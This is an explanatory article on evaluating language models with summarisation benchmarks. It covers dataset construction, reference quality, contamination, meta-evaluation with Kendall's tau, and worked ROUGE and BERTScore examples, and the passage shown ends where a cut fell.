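# Evaluating language models on summarisation benchmarks, and what the comparisons can show

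## What a summarisation benchmark consists of

A summarisation benchmark is a standard test for computer programs that shorten text. It has a fixed set of documents, an instruction to summarise them, and a method of scoring the results. Researchers run every program on these documents, average each program's scores and rank the programs. Developers treat the ranking as evidence that a new method works, and companies and public bodies consult it when choosing a product.

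*A Comprehensive Survey on Process-Oriented Automatic Text Summarization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to the 1950s, when Luhn selected sentences by the frequency of their key words. Nearly all the programs tested today are language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) defines a summary as "a reductive transformation of source text to summary text" that selects or generalises what is important in the source. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as important. Benchmark builders usually do this through a series of small choices, some of which look purely technical.

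### One document through a benchmark

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 language models for use in German public administration. The test used 1,530 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, written in German. Most of the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and all date from 2023 to 2025.

The first component of a summarisation benchmark is its source documents. Dalerci and colleagues chose rulings averaging about 1,950 tokens (roughly, words), 850 European Union laws, 40 texts typical of ministry work and 1,530 ministry publications. For the large existing collections, they kept adding documents until the average scores stopped changing. Benchmark designers must also decide how to handle documents that exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Dalerci and colleagues cut off the end of such documents.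 The ministry publications average some 23,000 tokens and a few of the models have windows of 4,000 or 8,000, so those models summarised less than half of a typical publication.

The next component is the instruction, which makes length, format and intended reader part of the test. For the court ruling, the model must write a brief "Regeste", the headnote that customarily accompanies a Swiss ruling. For the 40 ministry texts, it must write five to eight numbered points.

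The model then writes its summary using settings chosen by the evaluators. One setting, temperature, controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Dalerci and colleagues left it at each model's default. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) set it to zero, which makes the output close to repeatable.

The next step is to compare the summary with a reference summary, which in *MÖVE* is a headnote of about 75 tokens. *MÖVE* combines four numbers with equal weight. Two measure how similar the summary and the reference are in meaning. For the third, a language model lists the claims in both texts and checks which ones match. The fourth is the share of a model's summaries that are in German. None of the four compares the summary with the ruling, so a true and useful statement that the headnote omits can lower the score. Other benchmarks use human raters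 at this step, or several references for each document. Using several references also requires choosing how to combine the scores. *SCURank* (2026) keeps the highest, which raises every model's score compared with taking the average.

The benchmark then averages the scores, first over the documents in each collection and then over the four collections. The 40 ministry texts therefore count for as much as the 1,530 rulings. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two collections and 27th on the Swiss rulings, and placed fourth in the overall average.

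The last step is to rank the models by their average scores. Mistral Large 3 led with 0.780, two models tied at 0.770, and the tenth had 0.755. The average over all models was 0.730 on the European laws and 0.625 on the ministry publications. This difference between document sets is about four times the difference between first place and tenth, so a score of 0.75 means little unless it is compared with other scores on the same documents.

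### Kinds of summary and kinds of model

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. A program scores each sentence for importance and keeps the top few. This takes little computation and preserves exact terminology, but the copied sentences can repeat one another or fit together badly. Language models normally produce abstractive summaries, which paraphrase and condense the source in new sentences.

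Copying sentences from the source also helps prevent invented content. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for agreement with the source. Four extractive systems averaged between 4.97 and 4.99, including one that took the first three sentences of each article. The abstractive systems of the time ranged from 3.27 to 4.96. But a copied sentence can mislead. For example, if "She denied it" now follows a sentence about another woman, "she" will seem to refer to the wrong person. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) treats such broken references as a separate type of error.

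A second distinction is between generic summaries, which cover whatever matters in the source as a whole, and aspect-based summaries, which cover only one kind of content, such as a client's symptoms and history in a counselling note. Sparck Jones described an early form of this contrast, between systems that let the important content emerge from each text and systems that look for facts chosen in advance, "regardless of source status". An excellent generic summary of a counselling session might still fail as an aspect-based one because half of it covers other things.

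Models also differ in how they are prepared for the test. Fine-tuning means training a model further on pairs of documents and summaries from one dataset. Nearly all the models that Fabbri and colleagues collected were fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with about 287,000 training pairs. A fine-tuned model has learned the length, tone and conventions of the references used to score it. Prompting means giving a general model an instruction, such as "Summarise the article in three sentences", with no further training. A prompted model has only the instruction to go on, so its score depends on the wording as well as the model.

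The effect of the instruction's wording varies. Liu and colleagues compared a detailed instruction with a one-sentence instruction on 120 documents. Raters judging faithfulness to the facts preferred the human-written summary to the models' summaries in 68% of comparisons under the detailed instruction and 74% under the short one. This six-point difference is modest, but it is larger than many of the gaps between adjacent models in a ranking.

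### Four qualities of a summary

Most schemes for judging summaries assess some version of four qualities. *Faithfulness* is whether the source supports everything in the summary. *Coverage* is the share of the source's important content that the summary keeps. *Coherence* is whether the sentences, in their given order, form a connected and readable text. *Conciseness* is whether the summary avoids repetition, padding and tangents.

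Papers use different names for the same criteria. Fabbri and colleagues call faithfulness "consistency", and their "relevance" combines coverage with conciseness. They also rate fluency, the quality of individual sentences. The same name can also mean different things in different papers. Liu and colleagues let raters check some claims against outside reference works, which brings their "faithfulness" closer to factuality, meaning whether a statement is true according to any reliable source.

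*DUALVIEW* (2026) gives definitions that turn three of the qualities into fractions. Faithfulness is the fraction of summary sentences without factual errors. Coverage (there "completeness") is the fraction of the source's key facts that appear in the summary, and conciseness is the fraction of summary sentences that contain at least one key fact. Suppose a two-sentence source:

"On Tuesday the council voted to close the Elm Street library in June. Its staff will move to the central branch, and the council will review the closure after a year."

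The source has four key facts: the closure, the month, the move and the review. One summary reads, "The council voted to close the Elm Street library. The vote took place on Tuesday." Both sentences are correct, so faithfulness is 2/2. Coverage is only 1/4 because the summary includes just the closure, and conciseness is 1/2 because the second sentence contains no key fact. Another summary reads, "The Elm Street library will close in July. Its staff will move to the central branch, and the council will review the closure after a year." Coverage rises to 3/4 and conciseness to 2/2, but the wrong month lowers faithfulness to 1/2. Swapping the two sentences of this summary would make it less coherent, because the reader would reach "its staff" before learning whose staff they are, but all three fractions would stay the same.

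Real summaries can also score well on one quality and badly on another. Fabbri and colleagues show several machine summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One scored 5.0 for consistency but 1.7 for fluency, because it was accurate but had the word "camera" three times in a row. Another scored 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency, because it read well but included the false claim that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover".

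A fraction gives every error the same weight. Getting the month wrong lowers the library summary's score as much as getting the library wrong would have. Rating scales can account for severity. On the 0-to-5 scale in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a summary with a minor unsupported detail still gets 4 for faithfulness, and one with several unsupported claims about who did what gets 2. But a rater then has to judge which details are minor. The fraction also depends on judgement, since somebody had to decide that the day of the vote in the library example was not a key fact.

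That decision depends on who will read the summary and why. Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, or illusion, and held that the situation, the audience and the use together determine what a summary should be like. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) found that research had still paid these factors little attention. A news reader wants the main event in plain words. A lawyer needs the date on which a law takes effect and the exact difference between "shall" and "may", so a paraphrase that helps the news reader may be an error for the lawyer. A therapist preparing the next session needs the client's symptoms, what has changed since last time and what the two of them agreed to try, but may not need a balanced account of the whole conversation. Criteria such as completeness are also defined differently for different uses. For customer support, *Incremental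 Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) scores completeness with yes-or-no questions about the customer's problem, the agent's promises and the agent's solution, so even a perfect score would not show how well the same model summarises a court ruling.

### Testing the metric itself

Human rating is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks rely on a metric, a rule or program that turns a summary into a number. Researchers usually check whether a metric is reliable with a meta-evaluation, in which people rate a sample of summaries, the metric scores the same summaries, and the researchers calculate how well the two sets of scores agree. Fabbri and colleagues built a widely used set of ratings for this purpose, covering 16 systems and 100 articles, with three expert scores for every summary on each quality. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) still uses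 these ratings to test language models as judges.

Researchers measure a metric's agreement with raters at two levels. At the summary level, they compare how the metric and the raters rank the different systems' summaries of each document, then average the agreement over all documents. At the system level, they first average each system's metric scores and rater scores over all documents, then compare the two resulting rankings of the systems. The two levels can give sharply different results.

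| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, system A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Human rating, system B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Metric, system A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Metric, system B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

On every document, the metric gives the higher score to the summary that the raters thought worse. Yet system A has the higher average score from both the metric and the raters, so agreement is perfect at the system level and as bad as possible at the summary level. This metric might be useful for ranking models, but it would be useless for choosing between two summaries of the same document.

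The common measure of agreement between two orderings is Kendall's tau (τ). It looks at every possible pair of systems and asks whether both orderings put the same one ahead. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose raters order four systems A, B, C, D, and a metric orders them A, C, B, D. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the same order in both lists and one, B and C, is reversed, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. This is lower than the share of pairs in the same order, which is 5/6, or 0.83. Identical orderings give a τ of 1, opposite orderings give −1, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree. When scores tie, researchers generally use tau-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator for the tied pairs.

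Tau doesn't account for how far apart two systems are in quality. Reversing two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as reversing a good one and a poor one, and ordering an obviously unequal pair correctly raises it as much as ordering a close pair correctly. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, argue that this makes metrics look more reliable than they are in practice, because the systems in a typical meta-evaluation differ widely in quality, whereas a new paper usually reports a small gain over the previous best. In their survey, the average gain on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 points of ROUGE, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with its reference. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the order by ROUGE had almost no relation to the order by human rating.

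Estimates of how well a metric agrees with human ratings are rough. For one version of ROUGE on the ratings of Fabbri and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which includes both no agreement and strong agreement. Using the metric to score the systems on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 rated ones narrowed such intervals by about half on average. This did not make the human rankings more reliable. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of rated documents and ranked the systems by human rating on each, the two rankings agreed with a τ of at most about 0.8 to 0.85.

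## Where the test documents and reference summaries come from

Early summarisation benchmarks were small because people had to write every reference. The DUC collections of 2003 and 2004, which were the standard tests for years, contain 624 and 500 documents. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) describes these collections as too small to train a large neural network, and introduces a far larger dataset, CNN/DailyMail, converted from an existing reading comprehension test.

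### Two datasets from news websites

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) describes the reading test, which was built from about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles. Both websites print a few bullet points with each article. Hermann and colleagues removed a name from a bullet point and asked a program to fill the gap using the article, as in "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says". The 2016 conversion put each article's bullet points back in their original order and treated each one as a sentence of a summary. The summaries average 53 words and the articles 766.

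XSum, short for "extreme summarisation", takes its reference summaries from the first sentence of BBC articles, which often sums up the story. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, removed this sentence from 226,711 articles and used it as the reference summary for the remaining text. One reference reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The source text for that summary begins, "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach".

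Journalists wrote these half a million references for web pages, where the bullet points or opening sentence would appear next to the full article. Many therefore make poor summaries. Bullet points, for example, need not connect with one another. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) shows a CNN/DailyMail reference about an expensive handbag. It starts with a "rare tote", moves on to its value as an investment, and names Hermes only at the end, as a brand that two celebrities like. A reader who has not seen the article cannot tell that Hermes made the bag.

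In XSum, removing an article's opening sentence also removes any fact that appeared only there. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The reference summary says the election is in 2016, but the remaining text doesn't give the year, so a model can match the reference only by guessing the year or already knowing it. One fine-tuned model did supply "2016", but it also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin who wanted to be Labour's candidate.

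Another problem is that news writers put the main facts first. Narayan and colleagues scored a program that only copies an article's opening sentences. On the Daily Mail articles it reached 40.7 on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The best possible choice of sentences would have reached 55.1. Trained abstractive systems of the time often failed to beat the copying program. Copying works much less well on XSum, where the first remaining sentence scored only 16.3.

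A model that neglects the later parts of its input may therefore lose little on CNN/DailyMail and still fail on a meeting where the decision comes at the end. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of product reviews and media interviews were slightly more similar to the beginning of the source than to the end. Average similarity scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and from 0.82 to 0.84 for the end.

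### Reports, papers, patents and conversations

Later datasets moved away from news, and many use longer documents. GovReport contains US government reports, PubMed medical papers, BIGPATENT patents and QMSum meeting transcripts. SAMSum contains short messenger chats.

| Dataset | Size | Average source length | Origin of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 312,000 articles | 770 words | Website bullet points |
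| XSum | 227,000 articles | 430 words | Opening sentence |
| GovReport | 19,500 reports | 9,400 words | Summary published with the report |
| PubMed | 133,000 papers | 3,000 words | Authors' abstract |
| BIGPATENT | 1.3 million patents | 3,600 words | Patent's abstract |
| SAMSum | 16,000 chats | 100 words | Written for the dataset |
| QMSum | 232 meetings | 9,100 words | Written for the dataset |

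The largest datasets still rely on text that people had already written for another purpose. Conversations rarely come with a summary, so SAMSum and QMSum use summaries that people were paid to write, and both datasets are much smaller. Language experts made up the SAMSum chats to resemble real messages.

An abstract is closer to a proper summary than a set of bullet points is, but using it as the reference still affects which summaries score highest. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers by models and by researchers. When the reference was another researcher's summary, the human summaries scored highest on ROUGE and two other metrics. The pattern changed when the reference was the paper's abstract, possibly because the researchers' summaries drew on the full paper.

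Most datasets also have only one reference per document, and another competent writer would have produced a different one. *References Matter* (2025) used three datasets with several human summaries per document and ranked the same systems 100 times, choosing the references at random each time. With one reference per document, the ROUGE rankings agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Metrics that compare meaning rather than exact words gave more stable rankings. A model's place in a ROUGE ranking therefore depends partly on whose summary the dataset happens to contain.

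### What raters thought of the references

Zhang and colleagues had people rate the CNN/DailyMail and XSum references on the same scales as the models' summaries. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024, and its models are now obsolete. They tested ten models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Four had undergone instruction tuning, further training in following written requests. They also included Pegasus and BRIO, two older models fine-tuned for summarisation.

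The study used 100 articles from each dataset. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Some models received only an instruction. In another condition, the prompt also included five example articles with their reference summaries.

| | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail: relevance | XSum: faithfulness | XSum: relevance |
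|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus (fine-tuned) | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, no examples | 0.76 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 3.52 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 0.98 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.33 |

The XSum references scored 0.37 for faithfulness, against 0.97 for the best model, Instruct Davinci. Such a low score would be expected if the opening sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article lacks. The CNN/DailyMail references did better, but most systems still beat them.

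Bad references also made the models' own summaries less faithful. Five XSum examples in the prompt lowered Instruct Davinci's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77, though its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. The model seems to have imitated both the polished style of BBC opening sentences and their tendency to include unsupported facts. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked unusually short articles for the examples, so typical ones might have had a larger or smaller effect. The results for fine-tuned models fit the same explanation. Pegasus scored 0.97 for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail but 0.57 on XSum. Its weak XSum result may therefore reflect the training data more than any fault in fine-tuning, which is why Zhang and colleagues left open whether prompting or fine-tuning works better.

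They were more confident about instruction tuning. With no examples in the prompt, an instruction-tuned model with 350 million parameters scored 4.26 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 without instruction tuning scored 3.50, partly because it often wrote something other than the requested summary.

The quality of the references also determined what the metrics measured. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L (a version of ROUGE that accounts for word order) agreed fairly well with the relevance ratings, with a system-level τ of 0.72. On XSum, its τ with faithfulness was −0.27, so systems whose summaries were closer to the references tended to be less faithful. Its τ with coherence on XSum was 0.71, and raters scored those references well only on coherence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the XSum references with better ones, the correlation with faithfulness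 became positive.

The better references came from six freelance writers, who earned $4 per article. They covered 50 articles from each dataset. Each article had three writers, who each summarised it in about 50 words. Crowd workers rated a sample of these summaries at 0.93 for faithfulness, compared with an average of 0.98 for the model's. The writers' summaries scored higher for coherence, at 4.39 to the model's 4.26.

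Zhang and colleagues then compared the writers' summaries directly with Instruct Davinci's. Length can sway raters, so they matched the two sets for length. The model always overran, so they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. It copied much longer passages from the article than the writers did, averaging 12 words to their two. Six raters, one of whom had been among the writers, each judged the same 100 pairs. Overall, they preferred the writers' summaries and the model's equally often.

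The raters disagreed a good deal despite this tie. Each had a stable preference, some for the writers and others for the model. Their agreement on which summary was better was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed more about which summary contained more facts, at 0.32. The rater who had also worked as a writer paraphrased heavily in their own summaries but still chose the model's more literal ones 57% of the time. With only six raters and such stable preferences, a different six could well have produced a clear winner. The finding that the model matched the writers is therefore weaker than the even split suggests, and later studies have disputed it.

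### Test data inside the training data

A test is less informative if the model has already seen the answers. *Contamination* means that test material was in a model's training data. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count only leaks that reveal something about the correct output, such as a reference summary or a paraphrase of it. Other researchers also count leaks of the source documents without their reference summaries.

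Summarisation test sets can easily end up in a language model's training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes two ways this can happen when the training data is collected from the web. The dataset may be made from web pages, as CNN/DailyMail is, or somebody may upload the finished dataset to a public site.

There are signs that some models were trained on XSum text. *PEGASUS* (2019), which introduced the fine-tuned model of that name, found that 15% to 20% of the XSum test references overlapped heavily with the model's web training data. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) measured how predictable XSum text was to several early open models, using as a baseline BBC articles from June 2023, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. The XSum text was predictable enough to suggest that all of the models had memorised some of it.

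This overlap may not raise scores much. In the *PEGASUS* experiments, removing the overlapping examples changed ROUGE by no more than 1%. Palavalli and colleagues ran a more controlled test with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. They continued its general training with a test set mixed in, then fine-tuned it on ordinary training pairs. They trained a second version the same way, but with other pairs from the same dataset in place of the test set. Both versions usually beat a model that was only fine-tuned, by about the same amount, so training on similar text seems to explain most of the gain. Scores rose further only when they fine-tuned the model directly on the test pairs.

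If anything, this design should exaggerate the effect of contamination. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of translation, points to evidence that test data inflates scores more when it is added late in training, which is when Palavalli and colleagues added theirs. But GPT-2's original training data may have included some of the test articles, which would shrink the measured difference. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and larger models can memorise more.

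For newer models, researchers mostly try to screen out contaminated examples or collect new ones. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) checked each candidate test example for contamination and limited flagged examples to less than 1% of the test set. *NexusSum* (2025) compared one model's summaries of books, films and television episodes with the references and found that at most 2% of the word sequences overlapped. Such low overlap rules out wholesale copying from memory, but a model could still have learned from a plot summary which events matter and described them in new words.

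In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected BBC articles from January to March 2024 and tested small models on these as well as on XSum. The seven best models, which averaged between 71 and 74 points, scored 0.1 to 1.1 points lower on the new articles. This drop is small, and the new articles may have been harder. However, they had replaced the original XSum references with new ones written by language models, so a model that had memorised the originals would have gained little. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether familiarity with the articles helps.

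Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write new reference summaries for 120 documents from five datasets, without using AI tools. On a 5-point scale, the human lead over the models in informativeness and faithfulness was 0.03 to 0.09 points larger with the new summaries than with the old references. Liu and colleagues conclude that contamination had made the human lead look smaller than it was. But the new writers also received the same detailed instructions as the models, which the original writers had not, and this could account for a change of that size.

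Contamination could matter much more for famous texts. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 classic books, either from the full text or from the title and author alone. The two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. Summaries made from the full text won on average, but for a few books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, summaries from memory often won. The judges saw the two summaries but not the book, so an invented episode could have counted as extra detail. Even so, a model that can produce a competitive summary of a book from memory can score well on that book without being good at summarising.

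The most common safeguard is to test on documents published after a model's training data ended, but newer models need newer documents. The BBC articles from early 2024 no longer qualify for a model trained in 2026. New articles can also report old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, found that models could judge some newly published claims from information that was public before their training data ended. Background paragraphs in news stories raise the same problem for summarisation.

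Evaluators also cannot tell whether a model has seen the test documents just by checking whether its scores fall on documents published after its training data ends. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to reword question sets on which models had shown such a fall, keeping the answers the same. The fall disappeared, so a model that does equally well on old and new documents may still have seen the old ones.

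### References written by language models

If the original references are poor and human writers need a quarter of an hour for each new one, a strong language model can write them instead. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen1.5-72B and Llama2-70B for two-sentence summaries of 2,000 news articles, scored 21 smaller models against each set, and averaged the results.

They first checked the idea on articles that already had human ratings, including those from Zhang and colleagues. With the original references, BERTScore (a metric that compares numerical representations of words) had an average system-level τ of 0.43 with human ratings of relevance. With references written by Qwen or Llama, it rose to 0.73 or 0.74. Most of the increase came from the datasets with the worst initial agreement, and on XSum τ rose from 0.22 to about 0.65. The results for coherence were mixed. On XSum, BERTScore's agreement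 with the coherence ratings fell from 0.69 to 0.60, which makes sense because the original references were coherent.

Xu and colleagues also had six people rate five of the small models on 20 of the new BBC articles, and ranking the models by BERTScore gave the same order as the human ratings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs of models were easy to order, with average ratings ranging from 1.37 to 4.23 out of 5.

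Scoring summaries against a model-written reference risks circularity, because the score measures how closely a summary resembles that model's work. If the reference contains a mistake, a summary with the same mistake scores higher for it. Models from the same family may also write alike. Xu and colleagues raised both problems and used two reference models to limit their effect.

Their scores are weak evidence that the second worry is justified. On both XSum and CNN/DailyMail, Phi-3-Mini scored slightly higher than the instruction-tuned version of Llama3.2-3B when Qwen had written the references, and slightly lower when Llama2 had. The differences are all under half a point, so they could be due to chance. But differences this small often decide the order at the top of a ranking, and averaging over two reference models does not help a model that resembles neither.

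Language models' summaries of a document also differ less from one another than people's do, according to *References Matter*, which warns that replacing human references with them could introduce bias. Adding references from a second or third model may therefore widen the range of acceptable summaries less than adding one from another person would.

Evaluation becomes more circular when language models also write the training summaries and judge the results. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) trained small models on summaries written by large ones. The small models scored as well as the large ones or better when a language model was the judge. They may have learned to summarise well, or to write what a language model rates highly. A comparison with human raters was meant to help settle this, but the expert raters hardly agreed with one another (average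 agreement was 0.044).

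## Scoring by word overlap and by embeddings

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, measures how many words a summary and its reference share. BERTScore, from 2019, also counts words with similar meanings, so "badly" can be a near match for "poor". Neither metric uses the source document.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Apart from that, the formulas are the same:

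precision = matches / number of words (or pairs) in the summary

recall = matches / number of words (or pairs) in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the summary uses a word twice and the reference uses it once, that counts as one match. F1 combines precision, which alone would favour very short summaries, with recall, which alone would favour very long ones. It is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts.

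ROUGE-L accounts for word order across the whole text. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. It uses the length of this series in place of "matches" in the ROUGE-1 formulas.

Suppose the reference summary of a short counselling note is "Client reports poor sleep and denies suicidal thoughts." One model writes Summary A, "Client reports poor sleep and suicidal thoughts." Another writes Summary B, "She is sleeping badly but has no thoughts of suicide." Summary B is correct, but Summary A reverses the most important fact in the note.

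The reference has eight words. A has seven, all of them in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 7/7, its recall is 7/8 and its F1 is 14/15, or 0.93. B has ten words and shares only "thoughts", so its F1 is 2/18, or 0.11. For ROUGE-2, the reference contains seven pairs of adjacent words and A contains six. Five pairs match, so A's F1 is 10/13, or 0.77. B has no matching pairs, so its F1 is 0.

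Summary C, "Client denies poor sleep and reports suicidal thoughts," gets both findings wrong but uses the same eight words as the reference.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves out "denies" | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| B: correct, in other words | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| C: swaps "reports" and "denies" | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

C scores lower on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L because the word order has changed, but it still scores far higher than B. Some ROUGE programs reduce words to their stems first, so that "sleeping" matches "sleep" and "suicide" matches "suicidal". Stemming would raise B's ROUGE-1 to 0.33, still about a third of A's. The basic problem is that "denies" is one word among eight and counts for no more than "and".

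A one-sentence example exaggerates how erratic ROUGE is, because a benchmark averages scores over hundreds of documents, which evens out some of the chance effects of wording. But averaging also hides rare errors. If a model reversed a denial of suicidal thoughts in five notes out of 500, its average ROUGE score would hardly change.

### Comparing words by meaning

Word matching also fails on ordinary paraphrases. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) use the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. By ROUGE-1, "people like visiting places abroad" scores 0.44 and "consumers prefer imported cars" scores 0.25, although only the second means the same as the reference. They developed BERTScore to try to fix this.

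BERTScore splits both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model such as BERT turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The word "bank" gets a different embedding in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. BERTScore then calculates the cosine similarity between each token's embedding in one text and each token's embedding in the other. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

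Next, the program matches each token to its most similar counterpart in the other text. Several tokens may have the same counterpart. Recall is the average of these best similarities over the reference's tokens, and precision is the average over the summary's tokens. For a reference with m tokens r₁ to rₘ and a summary with tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, recall is

R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, sⱼ).

F1 combines precision and recall as before. For example, suppose the reference is "poor sleep", the summary is "sleeping very badly", and the similarities (invented here) are these:

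| | sleeping | very | badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 0.82 | 0.83 | **0.90** |
| sleep | **0.96** | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Recall is the average of the two numbers in bold, 0.93. For precision, "sleeping" contributes 0.96, "badly" 0.90 and "very" 0.83, which average 0.90. F1 is therefore 0.91, while ROUGE-1 would be 0 because the texts have no word in common. An optional step gives rare words more weight than common ones, so "suicidal" could count for more than "and".

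Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image captioning systems, but not on summaries. It usually agreed with human ratings better than word matching did. They also used translation data to choose which layer of the language model supplies the embeddings. The case for using BERTScore on summaries therefore depends on later studies, whose results are more mixed.

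### Why the scores crowd together

In the invented example, "very" has no real counterpart in the reference but still adds 0.83. Something similar happens in practice. Zhang, Kishore and Wu report in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* that scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.95 with embeddings from RoBERTa-large, BERTScore's usual model for English. The 2019 paper suggests that the geometry of the embeddings is responsible. If embeddings point in roughly the same direction, even unrelated words will have a high cosine similarity. Taking the best match for each token raises the scores further.

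The authors offer a rescaled BERTScore that is easier to read. They pair sentences at random, take the average score of these unrelated pairs as a baseline b, and convert each score X to (X − b)/(1 − b). An unrelated pair then scores about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. In an example from *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the page for the authors' software, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759. This implies a baseline of about 0.83, so two unrelated English sentences would typically score 0.83 before rescaling.

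A raw BERTScore of 0.86 may look excellent but be quite close to the bottom of the usable range. A difference of 0.01 between two systems becomes about 0.06 after rescaling. The order of the systems stays the same, because rescaling stretches every score by the same formula. But raw scores are not comparable with rescaled ones, and neither are scores based on different language models comparable with each other.

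### What BERTScore does with a missing "denies"

BERTScore should raise Summary B's score considerably, since "sleeping", "badly" and "suicide" all have close counterparts in the reference. It should penalise Summary A only slightly, because every word in A appears in the reference and A lacks only the reference's "denies". If the best match for "denies" were 0.85 and the other seven words matched almost perfectly, A's recall would still be about 0.98. BERTScore probably narrows the gap between the two summaries without putting B ahead.

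Tests of negation support this guess. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several earlier experiments. One compared 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences and found that metrics based on BERT gave the negated versions high similarity scores. Two larger studies, which included BERTScore, found that most metrics detected negations poorly and that their scores differed strongly from human judgement.

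Anschütz and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in BLEURT, a related metric that learns from human ratings. They fine-tuned a small version of it on translation ratings and about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them negated and half paraphrased. On a separate set of translations with deliberate errors, a standard version of BLEURT deducted 0.15 points for negating a sentence, about a fifth of what it deducted for a completely unrelated sentence. With the new version, that share rose to more than half. Both versions deducted only about 5% as much for wrong numbers as for an unrelated sentence, so training on negation did little to help the metric detect errors such as a wrong dose, which might matter just as much in a clinical note.

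BERTScore has the same weakness with numbers. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for harmful changes that leave BERTScore nearly unaffected. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" in one sentence raised the sentence's score by 0.28%. The search was designed to find such failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

### When people and metrics disagreed: GPT-3 in 2022

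Deutsch and colleagues found that ROUGE was weak on small differences, but researchers still generally trusted gaps of five points or more. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, then found a ROUGE gap of about seven points in the wrong direction.

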